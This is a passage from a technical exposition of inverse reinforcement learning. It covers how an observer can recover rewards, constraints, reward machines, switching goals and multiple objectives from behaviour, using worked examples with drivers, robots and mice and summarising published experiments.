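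If she is indifferent to time in town, the observer can leave it off the list. The observer can then still recover the weight on fuel when her hours in town are limited, because the ranks, 1 and 3, add up to 4. In general, each active constraint lowers the maximum number of recoverable weights by one, unless its cost is a combination of shaping terms and the other active costs. In the town with 100 states and four actions, two active constraints lower the maximum from 300 to 298, which is a small loss unless the observer wanted to know about the two constrained quantities.

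Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tried the test on a grid of 36 cells. Their agent moved up, down, left or right, and ended up in a random neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The reward was 0.5 per step in two cells and zero in the others. The agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The observer knew the agent's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. They used two lists of features, one with an entry for each of the 20 cells on the edge of the grid and one with an entry for each of the 36 cells. They then lifted the limits and measured how far the best policy for the recovered reward fell short, per step, of the best policy for the true reward.

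| Observer | Features | Loss with the same limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits | 20 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Knows the limits | 36 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The list of 20 passes the test, and the recovered reward transfers almost perfectly. The list of 36 fails because the cost of being in a restricted area is the sum of the features for its cells, but its loss is still small, at 0.0017. The shorter list also benefited from a correct assumption that no interior cell gave any reward.

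For the observer who ignored the limits, the longer feature list matched the agent's behaviour better than the shorter one but transferred worse. The longer list has a feature for every cell, so the observer can explain why the agent stays out of the restricted areas by giving those cells negative rewards. Once the limits are removed, the agent walks through those cells freely, but the observer still predicts that it will avoid them. The observer is less able to do this with the shorter list, so the initial fit is worse but the later predictions are better.

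When the researchers increased the number of sampled runs from 10 to 10,000, the error in the recovered policy fell towards zero if the observer knew the limits but remained large if it didn't. They also compared two ways of restricting the size of the weights. Capping the sum of the absolute weights gave rewards much closer to the true one. This cap favours rewards with few non-zero cells, and the true reward had few.

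### A limit and a penalty that look the same

Those negative rewards are an instance of a general equivalence. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces a limit with a charge for each unit of cost, and adjusts the charge until the agent chooses to stop exactly at the limit. With a charge of ξ on the toll road, the driver maximises

2p + H(p) − ξ(p − 0.75)

where H(p) is the entropy of her choice. The slope is 2 − ξ − ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at p = 0.75 when ξ = 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. So a driver with no limit and a dislike of tolls worth 0.90 behaves exactly like the driver with the allowance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this works for any number of states and constraints, provided that the agent has the randomness bonus or another strictly convex penalty. A constrained agent with reward r then has the same best policy as an unconstrained agent with reward

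r − Σᵢ ξᵢ*Ψᵢ

where ξᵢ* is the right charge for constraint i, and zero if the constraint is inactive.

The right charge depends on the environment, however, so the two drivers part ways when something changes.

| Change | Driver with the allowance | Driver with a penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Toll road improves, raising its reward by 1 | 75% | 89% |
| Roadworks lower the toll road's reward by 1 | 73% | 52% |
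| Employer removes the allowance limit | 88% | 75% |

The percentages are the share of mornings on which each driver takes the toll road. When the road improves, the charge needed to hold the first driver at 75% rises from 0.90 to 1.90. When the roadworks start, the charge falls to zero because she no longer wants her full allowance. The second driver's penalty stays at 0.90 in both cases.

The equivalence does not hold for a perfectly optimal driver. With a reward gap of 2, she takes the toll road on exactly 75% of mornings, because that is the most she is allowed. The charge that would make her willing to stop there is 2, but that charge makes her indifferent between the roads, so she might take the toll road on 75% of mornings or on none.

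Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how inferring a reward correction instead of a ban can lead to danger. In their example, one route has a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and another has a reward of 1 and is safe. The agent takes the safe one. An observer who knows both rewards explains this with a correction of, say, −1.5 for the unsafe state, which lowers the first route to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe route has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one has 0.5. The same correction leaves the unsafe route ahead, 1 to 0.5, whereas an observer who had inferred a ban would still avoid it.

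A correction of −10 would have fitted the original behaviour equally well and kept the agent safe in this case, but a large enough reward on the unsafe route will outweigh any finite correction.

### Inferring the limits when the reward is known

So far the observer has known the constraints. Many researchers study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward and has to find the constraints. For example, an engineer may know that a vehicle should arrive quickly, but not which places its human driver has learned to avoid. In principle, if the agent could have earned more reward by doing something and didn't do it, the observer can infer that a constraint stopped it.

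For noisy agents, this becomes a question of probability. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that takes each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Banning something removes some of the paths and raises the probability of the others in proportion. If the banned paths had a total probability of q, the likelihood of N observed paths rises by a factor of

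1/(1 − q)ᴺ

as long as none of them breaks the ban. So the best ban is the one that rules out the most probable behaviour without ruling out anything that the agent did. A single exception is enough to eliminate a candidate.

Suppose the observer expects the driver, based on what is known of her tastes, to take a bridge on 80% of mornings, the ring road on 19% and a farm track on 1%. Instead, she takes the ring road on all ten mornings observed. Assuming a ban on the bridge multiplies the likelihood of this behaviour by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, so the observer has good reason to think that something keeps her off it. But assuming a ban on the farm track also raises the likelihood, by 11%. Any ban on something the agent hasn't done will raise the likelihood at least a little, so the observer needs a rule for when to stop adding bans.

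The conclusion about the bridge depends on the assumed reward being right. If the driver likes the view from the ring road and the observer doesn't know it, the observer will use the same calculation to infer a ban that doesn't exist. Scobee and Sastry addressed this in one experiment by first learning the reward from people who walked across an empty space. They then used the method to detect an obstacle from the paths people took when it was present.

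Later work extended the idea to larger problems. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) learned constraints in high-dimensional tasks without knowing how the environment responds to actions, and found that the constraints could carry over to agents with different bodies or rewards. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) considers agents with continuous movements and a hard limit, c(x,u) ≤ 0, at every moment. It uses the KKT conditions, which Lagrange multipliers must satisfy at an optimum. If the agent passes up a small change that would raise its reward, these conditions imply that it is touching a limit and give the direction the boundary faces at that point. They give much less information about parts of the boundary that the agent never reaches.

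Several sets of constraints can usually explain the same paths. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest set that makes the paths most likely, and notes that searching through all the combinations is intractable. It also describes an alternative, which is to learn how likely each action is to be safe, where "safe" means within the range of what the demonstrators did. That avoids the search but treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous. Yue and colleagues point out that the extreme version is to ban everything the expert didn't do. This is safe and fits the expert's paths perfectly, but an agent that obeys it may do badly in a new environment.

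A correct inference may still find a different constraint from the one the observer had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as the failures themselves. For instance, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second each second needs 25 metres to stop. A careful driver is never closer than that to a wall at that speed, so the observer infers that being closer is forbidden. If rain halves the braking, the car needs 50 metres, and the inferred rule permits distances at which the car can't avoid a crash. The rule "don't hit the wall" would have transferred to the wet road because it doesn't depend on the brakes.

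### Does the observer need constraints at all?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may be enough to infer constraints, since a penalty can reproduce the effect of a constraint. Methods like that of Anwar and colleagues learn a cost function c and a multiplier λ in separate steps, and train a policy on the reward r − λc. Only the product λc affects the policy, so doubling c and halving λ changes nothing. If the observer's set of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each one, the observer can learn the product directly, without a separate multiplier.

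Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method, which drops the multiplier, on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. The observer knew the ordinary reward, and the main measure was how much of it the trained robot earned before first breaking a constraint. With a few changes to stabilise learning, the simpler method beat an implementation of the older one on all four of the averages they computed, and it broke the constraints less often on three of the four. These results make it hard to argue that the multiplier is necessary for learning, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping it because, as Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge, the two implementations used different learning algorithms.

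Yue and colleagues replied that the simpler method learns faster but is less safe in new environments. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is lower for the simpler method by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. They then trained both methods on four small grids where reaching the goal was worth 1. In the new versions, the goal was worth between 2 and 15, and the agent's moves were random 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the goal's value can make a fixed penalty too small. The learned penalties led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the learned constraints kept the agent out.

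The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues carry the penalty over to the new environment at its old size, while Hugessen and colleagues say the learned function should be used as a constraint there, with a new multiplier. In the example with two routes, an observer who treats any state with a correction as forbidden will avoid the unsafe route, regardless of how they learned the correction. For an allowance, the observer also needs to know the limit, but if the constraint was active, the limit equals the agent's own average. The driver takes the toll road 75% of the time, so her allowance is 75%.

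The learning method matters less than whether the observer interprets the result as a limit on what the agent may do or as something the agent dislikes. Behaviour in the original environment can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same behaviour there. The observer needs another source of information, such as a traffic sign.

Constraints also have a smaller advantage when they limit a behaviour without banning it completely. Yue and colleagues prove that inferred bans keep the agent out of any forbidden area that the old and new environments share. They have no such guarantee for constraints that allow some time in a restricted area, since the agent can make up for that time by staying away later. They still expect an inferred constraint to do better than a penalty, because the constraint doesn't shift when the reward changes.

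### Recovering the reward and the limits together

The equivalence becomes a serious obstacle if the observer knows neither the reward nor the constraints. Any behaviour of an agent under an allowance could also come from an unconstrained agent with some other reward, so an observer who allows any reward never needs to assume a limit. Using fewer features can help. On the 36-cell grid, the observer who ignored the limits and had only the 20 edge features couldn't match the agent's behaviour, which is a sign that something was missing from the observer's model. With 36 features, penalties on the restricted cells could in principle have explained all of the agent's behaviour.

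Agents with different preferences can also reveal a constraint they share. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of traveller on a grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. One kind preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The method received ten paths from each kind, mixed together without labels. It sorts the paths into two groups by apparent preference, estimates the weights for each group, bans the unvisited cells whose removal most improves the fit across both groups, and repeats. It correctly identified the water as forbidden and recovered each group's preference.

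It also banned some plain cells that neither kind of traveller had happened to visit. How often this happens depends on the stopping threshold, the smallest improvement in average log-likelihood per path that justifies another ban. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. For the driver who never takes the bridge, banning the bridge improves the fit by 1.61 per morning. That ban raises the farm track's predicted share from 1% to 5%, and banning the track as well improves the fit by another 0.051. At a threshold of 0.5, the observer bans only the bridge. At 0.05 it also bans the farm track, and at 2 it bans nothing and misses the real constraint.

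On a five-by-five grid, the new method recovered the map of forbidden cells with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of agent and a known reward. The new method requires the number of groups in advance, and it can infer bans but not permissions.

The dislike of water that the method recovers for both kinds of traveller is suspect. Once the observer has banned the water cells, none of the remaining paths enters water, so the weight on water no longer affects how well the model fits, and the travellers' behaviour is equally consistent with a liking for water. Any dislike that remains was presumably left over from earlier rounds, when the method was still using the weight to explain why the travellers avoided water.

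In control engineering, the observer more often knows the limits but not the weights. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) covers this case when the observed movements are noisy. Noise matters more with constraints than without them, because the calculation depends on which limits are active. For example, a robot arm sliding along a wall may appear to be a millimetre away from it. An observer who takes that measurement literally will wrongly conclude that the wall wasn't limiting the arm, and will adjust the weights to explain why the arm came no closer.

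Finally, an observer who discovers a limit still has to decide whether it belongs to the agent's objective. Scobee and Sastry's examples include a speed limit of 100 km/h, which the driver ought to obey, and an engine that can't accelerate faster than 4 m/s², which is a property of the car. Both rule out certain behaviour, and the mathematics is the same for both. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers a robot that learns from a person whose available actions are restricted, possibly in ways the robot doesn't know. Suppose the person guides a robot arm to a cup with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time, so the arm goes right and then forward. If the robot learned this path as a preference or a rule, it would keep taking it even without the joystick, when it could move straight to the cup.

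## Goals that depend on conditions or change over time

So far we have assumed that the driver wants the same things throughout her journey, but many objectives involve an order or a condition, such as collecting a parcel before delivering it, or taking the motorway unless the radio has reported a crash. If the observer can see the fuel gauge, "refuel when the tank is low" is an ordinary feature that equals 1 when she stops for petrol with a low tank, and the rank test applies as usual. The difficulty starts when a condition depends on an earlier event that the observed state does not record.

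### A reward with a memory

A delivery driver works from a junction between a depot and a customer. Each move takes one step, and she returns to the junction after each stop. She earns 10 for each delivery but has to collect a parcel at the depot first. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, she turns towards the depot on 90% of her visits to the junction when the van is empty and on 6% when it is loaded. An observer who can't see into the van and ignores her previous stop sees her turn towards the depot 49% of the time, and concludes that she hardly cares which way she goes.

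A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It has a small set of *nodes*, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each event at each node. Researchers originally conceived it as a structured way of writing down a task for an artificial agent, as Toro Icarte and colleagues explain in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The delivery driver's machine has two nodes:

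| Node | She arrives at | Next node | Reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Depot | Loaded | 0 | 4.5 |
| Empty | Customer or junction | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded | Customer | Empty | 10 | 5 |
| Loaded | Depot or junction | Loaded | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column adds potential shaping that depends on the node, with a potential of 5 for "loaded" and 0 for "empty". This turns one reward into three, as in the coffee example, but the driving stays exactly the same.

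Each node has its own unknown rewards, so the observer here has to find six numbers instead of three, one for each place at each node. If rewards can depend on the state and action in any way, a second node also doubles the number of dimensions left undetermined, from 100 to 200 in the town with 100 states and four actions.

The observer also has to work out the nodes and the rules for moving between them. With k nodes and p kinds of event, each node needs a next node for every event, so there are k^(kp) possible sets of rules. The delivery driver example has 64 possible sets, and a task with four nodes and four kinds of event has about 4.3 billion.

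### Ruling out machines

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a way to search these possibilities. The agent has the randomness bonus. The observer knows the transition probabilities, which event each state counts as, and how the agent behaves in each state after every possible sequence of events up to some length. The observer does not see the rewards or the nodes.

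The method relies on the fact that if the agent behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. At the junction, the delivery driver turns towards the depot 90% of the time if she has just started work and 6% of the time if she has just been to the depot. A machine with one node can't produce both figures, so the observer can discard it. After a delivery she again turns towards the depot 90% of the time, but this doesn't prove that she is back at the original node, since two nodes can produce the same behaviour.

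Shehab and colleagues treat each possible move between nodes as a yes-or-no variable, and each pair of histories with different behaviour as a rule that the moves must obey. They give the rules to a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy logical conditions. They start with one node and add another whenever the solver finds no solution. Once the solver finds a machine, they treat each combination of state and node as a single state and recover the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

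How long do the histories have to be? For n states and at most u nodes, Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

n × u²

is enough. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a wrong candidate side by side while the agent moves around. The agent's state and the current node in each machine describe the situation completely, and there are at most nu² such combinations. A longer history must pass through some combination twice, and cutting out the stretch in between doesn't change where the history ends. So if any two histories expose the candidate as wrong, two histories of length nu² or less will do so too.

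Doubling the number of nodes therefore quadruples the guaranteed length, from 12 to 48 in the delivery driver's case. The number of histories grows much faster than their length. Four kinds of event can form 4,096 sequences of length 6 and 262,144 of length 9, although the map usually rules many of them out.

In their experiments, much shorter histories were enough:

| Task | States | Nodes | Guaranteed length | Length used | Machines that fit |
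|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6 |
| Same patrol, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | One, up to renaming |
| Stack three blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2 |
| Make two arrangements in order, avoiding a third | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | Over 1,000 |

The six machines for the patrol and the two for the stacking task are each the true machine for that task with its nodes renamed. The hallway left the patrol's objective unchanged but made it harder to recover, because the agent has to pass through the hallway between rooms and so takes longer to reach every node.

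The last task has the form "do A, then B, unless C has happened". If the robot makes the two arrangements in the right order, it gets a reward of 1 per step forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement first, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. Either way, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer who only starts watching then can't tell whether it succeeded or failed.

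When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three nodes, the solver found exactly one machine, up to renaming, and it is smaller than the true one. Three nodes can be enough because, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever has the same value as a single reward of 10. The machine can give that single reward on completion and then use the same final node for success and failure.

Their theorem guarantees only that the method recovers a machine *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning that the two lead to the same behaviour after every history that can occur in the given environment. Equivalent machines may give different predictions elsewhere. If the depot never closes, for example, the observer can't learn what the delivery driver would do on finding it shut.

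The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows the agent's probabilities exactly. If the true probabilities after two histories are 50% and 53%, the observer needs about 2,200 visits after each history before the difference reaches two standard errors. Treating a chance difference as real can force the solver to add a node that doesn't exist. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to finite sets of demonstrations and applies the method to a robot arm and to data from mice.

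### When the observer doesn't know which events matter

The observer in those experiments knew which squares made up each room. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop this assumption. Their observer sees only which squares the agent visits and how it behaves after each sequence of squares, and has to infer both the machine and which squares count as the same event. The guaranteed length is still nu², but there are far more histories, because the observer can no longer group those that pass through the same rooms.

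One of their tasks is a delivery like the one above, on a grid of 16 squares. The agent goes back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. With every history up to length 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. It correctly separated the pick-up point, drop-off point and danger zone from the other squares.

The observer can avoid examining every history by choosing which ones to ask about. The best choice is a pair of histories that half of the remaining candidates send to the same node and half send to different nodes. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, the observer can discard every candidate that sends them to the same node, but if it behaves the same, the observer can't discard any.

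On the delivery task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the histories of length 3. The researchers kept 10,000 of them and asked about up to 250 pairs at each greater length, using a sample of 100 candidates to choose the pairs. In all 15 trials, only the true solution remained by length 12. Asking about random pairs hadn't narrowed the candidates that far by length 20.

The savings on the four-room patrol were also large:

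| | Every history up to length 9 | Chosen histories up to length 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Running time | 2 hours | 1 hour |

With a sample of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the true solution by length 13. With 100 candidates, 25 did.

An agent may also need memory for reasons unrelated to its objective. Shehab and colleagues distinguish remembering progress through a task from remembering information about a world the agent can only partly see. If the driver turns left at a junction before lunch and right afterwards, she may have moved on to the next stage of her work or learned that the bridge on the left is closed.

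### Different goals on different days

Sometimes an agent's goal changes without any event the observer can see. Suppose the delivery driver is in a hurry on half of her working days and tries to save fuel on the others. She passes the same fork several times a day, and turns left 90% of the time on hurried days and 10% of the time on the others. An observer who sees only one turn per day finds that she goes left half the time, as she would if she had a single goal and no preference between the roads.

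With two turns per day, the observer can tell that indifference doesn't explain the driver's choices, because she makes the same turn both times on 82% of days instead of the expected 50%. But two turns don't identify her goals, because she would produce the same figures if she always went left on 39% of days and went left 18% of the time on the rest. A third turn can distinguish the two explanations, since she would go left all three times on 39.4% of days under this alternative and 36.5% under her actual goals.

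In general, K goals of this kind have 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K probabilities of going left and K − 1 independent shares of the days. If she passes the fork M times a day, the observer learns only the fraction of days on which she goes left 0, 1, 2 or up to M times. These fractions sum to one, so only M of them are independent. The observer therefore needs at least 2K − 1 turns per day, or nine for five goals, however many days she drives. More varied choices can reduce this number.

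*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents an early method for separating such goals. The method starts with random weights for each of K goals and computes the probability that each path came from each goal. It then refits each goal's weights, counting each path in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps.

The researchers tested the method on 12 paths across a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five paths came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five goals, but the method found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. One path by the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and after one round the method gave it a 30% chance of having come from the one who avoided them.

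On a simulated highway, a person imitated four kinds of driver, who either sought or avoided collisions and either did or didn't mind leaving the road. Separating their goals gave better results than inferring a single goal from all the driving. This is unsurprising, since drivers who seek collisions and drivers who avoid them can average out to one who is indifferent to collisions.

### One changing goal or several fixed ones?

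A goal can also change in the middle of a journey. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied this in mice, using recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). Two groups of ten mice spent seven hours moving freely through a dark maze with 127 nodes. One group was short of water and could find some at the end of one corridor. The other group was not short of water and had none in the maze.

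Finding a separate reward for every place at every moment would take 2,540 numbers for a 20-step visit. Ashwood and colleagues instead wrote the reward at time t as

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

where each *goal map* u gives every place a fixed reward, and the weights α change slowly over time. With two maps, this takes 294 numbers. They used a clustering algorithm to select similar visits, 200 from the thirsty group and 207 from the other, and held back a fifth of them to test predictions.

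For the thirsty mice, the method recovered a "water" map and a "home" map. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, but after about six seconds the entrance became more rewarding. For the other mice, the method recovered a "home" map and an "explore" map, which had rewards in many parts of the maze and a strongly negative reward at the entrance. The method predicted held-out visits much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

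The number of maps was less certain. In a simulation with two true maps, a model with three maps predicted the held-out paths as well as a model with two. For the thirsty mice, a third map repeated the water map.

The identity of the maps is also ambiguous. Let W and H be the water and home maps, with weights a and h. Then

aW + hH = ½(a + h)(W + H) + ½(a − h)(W − H)

so the same mouse could have one goal of reaching either place and another of preferring water to home. Ashwood and colleagues favour small rewards and slowly changing weights, but this doesn't decide between the two descriptions, which score equally on both once we rescale the maps. The total reward at each moment is the same either way, so the finding that home overtakes water doesn't depend on the choice.

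A more serious problem is that pooling visits from different mice can make sudden changes of goal look gradual. Suppose every mouse wants water at first and then suddenly wants to go home, but they switch at different times. In the pooled visits, the share heading home rises gradually, just as it would if all the mice shared one slowly changing goal. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to follow each visit separately, as with the repeated turns at the fork. Even then, the two cases differ only in how the weights change, since a sudden switch between two fixed goals is the same as one goal whose weights jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

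*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model in which goals switch suddenly to visits from the same two groups of mice. In this model, a mouse has one of K fixed goals at each step, and its chance of switching depends only on its current goal. With two goals, the model predicted held-back visits better than a model of gradual change did. For the mice that lacked water, the paper labelled these goals "thirsty" and "tired". Although individual switches were sudden, the probability of the thirsty goal fell gradually when averaged over 200 visits.

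Zhu and colleagues conclude that the animals' goals probably change in steps. Their comparison with Ashwood and colleagues' method is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two methods differ in more than whether goals change in steps or gradually. Ashwood and colleagues' method uses one schedule of weights for all visits, so it can't represent mice whose goals change at different times on different visits, whether suddenly or slowly. The methods also recover rewards differently, and in a simulated grid Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better even when both were allowed only one goal. A fairer test would fit gradual change to each visit separately.

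Selecting similar visits could introduce bias and distort the natural statistics of the behaviour, according to *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025).

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. The researchers found both two and three goals reasonable by a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, and chose three because that made more biological sense.

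An agent can appear to change goals when only its circumstances have changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) describe a driver who leaves the highway for another route when a toll comes into effect, and they treat this as a change of intention. But suppose the highway saves him ten minutes, the toll is £6, and he values a pound at two minutes. He will take the highway when it is free and avoid it when the toll applies, with the same objective throughout. An observer who considers time but not money would need two objectives to explain these choices, when a single objective that includes both is enough.

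Memory can also make an agent's goal seem to change. A mouse that avoids corridors it has just searched will behave differently on its second visit to a junction, even if it wants the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets both the rewards and the policy depend on recent history as well as on the current goal. Its model described animal behaviour better than models without this dependence.

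## Several objectives without a single score

A driver who will accept five extra minutes to save a litre of fuel can rank any two roads that differ in time and fuel. Some people have no such exchange rate. If we ask them whether a faster road is better than a safer one, they may say that neither is better, even though they don't think the two are equally good.

Researchers usually call such separate components "objectives". We will call them *goals*, and keep "objective" for everything an agent wants. Suppose the driver has two goals and scores three roads on each.

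| Road | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 8 | 5 |
| Country lane | 4 | 9 |
| High street | 6 | 4 |

The motorway *dominates* the high street because it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The motorway and the lane are *incomparable* because each is better than the other on at least one goal. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option dominates it, as is true of both the motorway and the lane.

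Incomparable options differ from equal ones in how a small improvement affects them. If the driver thought the motorway and the lane equally good, raising the motorway's speed to 8.1 would make it the better road. If she found them incomparable, they would still be incomparable after the change. An observer who sees only which road she takes may miss the difference, because she has to take one of them in either case.

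### A judge with four answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study a judge who compares two drives and can call the first better, worse, equal or incomparable. They keep the pairs that the judge can't decide between, as evidence that the goals conflict. Engineers who learn rewards from people's comparisons often discard such pairs.

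Let Δ₁, …, Δ_d be the differences between the two drives on the d goals, and S their sum. The spread of the differences is

D = √[(Δ₁ − S/d)² + … + (Δ_d − S/d)²]

which is zero when the first drive is ahead by the same amount on every goal. Each answer gets a score:

- better: S/2
- worse: −S/2
- equal: a
- incomparable: κD + b

The judge chooses among the answers as a noisily rational agent with β = 1 chooses among actions, with these scores in place of Q. The constants a and b set how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and κ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict. For two goals, with a = 1, b = 0 and κ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

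| Difference in speed | Difference in safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 6 | 0 | 64% | under 1% | 9% | 27% |

In the last row, the judge calls the two drives incomparable 27% of the time, even though one dominates the other by being faster and equally safe. This happens because D measures how unequal the differences are, whether or not they have opposite signs.

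### Different goals, same answers

The answers depend on the differences only through S and D, so the observer cannot detect a change to the goals that preserves both for every pair of drives. Drago and colleagues identify all such changes in their Theorem 3.5 for goals that are weighted sums of known features. The comparisons must be varied enough, which requires at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences for k features (55 for ten), because D² contains products of pairs of features.

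The observer can then recover a, b and the sum of the goals. The observer cannot separate the size of the disagreement between goals from κ, because doubling every departure from the average and halving κ leaves κD the same. The observer therefore has to fix κ at some value.

The remaining ambiguity consists of rotations and reflections that leave the line of equal differences in place. With two goals, the only such change is swapping their labels. With three, the differences are a point in space, which we can rotate around that line by any angle. A half-turn replaces each goal with two thirds of the total minus the goal itself. If one drive is ahead of another by 3 on speed and level with it on safety and comfort, the differences change from (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2). Both have S = 3 and D = 2.45, so the judge's answers have the same probabilities. But the first drive dominates the second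 under the true goals, while the two are incomparable under the rotated ones.

### Choosing a policy with the recovered goals

Suppose the observer takes a weighted sum of the recovered goals and finds the best policy for it. If the weights are equal, that policy is also best for the equally weighted sum of the true goals, because rotation preserves the sum. Otherwise, the policy is best for a sum that weights the true goals differently, possibly with negative weights.

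Theorem 3.7 gives a safe region. If the observer's κ is at least as large as the true one, the resulting policy is Pareto optimal for the true goals whenever the weights are within a distance of 1/√(d(d − 1)) from equal. This region shrinks quickly:

| Goals | Independent ways to rotate | Share of possible weightings in the safe region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 30% |
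| 5 | 6 | 13% |
| 10 | 36 | 0.06% |

Outside the region, the observer can choose badly. Suppose one policy beats another by 2, 2 and 10 on three goals. After a half-turn, the difference on the third recovered goal is ⅔ × 14 − 10 = −0.67. An observer who put all the weight on that goal would choose the policy that is worse on all three original goals.

For three goals, Drago and colleagues prove that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than B/4 on every goal at once, where B is the gap between the best and worst achievable values on the goal that varies most. They also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit.

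Some of the guarantees still hold above three goals, so the paper is too pessimistic in describing them as vacuous there. The results for equal weights and for the safe region hold for any number of goals. The argument behind the B/4 limit also extends, giving a limit of B/3 for four goals. As the number of goals grows, this limit approaches B and offers almost no protection.

### Is the model or the format to blame?

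Part of the trouble comes from using the spread to measure conflict. If there are four goals and one drive is better by 1 on three of them and worse by 1 on the fourth, then S/2 = 1 and D = 1.73, so κ must be above 0.577 for "incomparable" to win when such differences are scaled up. If a drive is instead better by 1 on a single goal and level on the rest, it dominates, so "better" should always beat "incomparable". In that case S/2 = 0.5 and D = 0.87, so κ must be below 0.577. No value of κ meets both requirements, and they are further apart with more than four goals.

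Drago and colleagues conjecture that the four-answer format itself limits how many goals an observer can recover. I doubt the limit is as low as two or three, because a judge who applied dominance exactly would reveal many more goals.

If one drive is clearly safer and more comfortable than another, the observer can gradually lower its speed until the judge's answer changes from "better" to "incomparable", which happens when the two drives are equally fast. By repeating this with other mixtures of features, the observer can map where the difference in speed is zero and so recover the weights behind that goal, up to scale. The same procedure works for any number of goals, as long as none is a positively weighted sum of the others and the observer can vary the features freely. Real judges are less exact, but limiting them to the four answers does not in itself prevent the observer from recovering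 the goals.

More generally, dominance doesn't depend on the goals' labels, so the observer needs outside information to know which goal is safety. The observer also can't be sure how many goals there are. Adding a third goal equal to the average of speed and safety never changes which road dominates which, and even a thousand mutually incomparable roads require only two goals that rank them in opposite orders.

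The observer could look for the fewest goals that fit, but even deciding whether three are enough for a finite set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Drago and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the number of goals, d.

### Why fitting is hard

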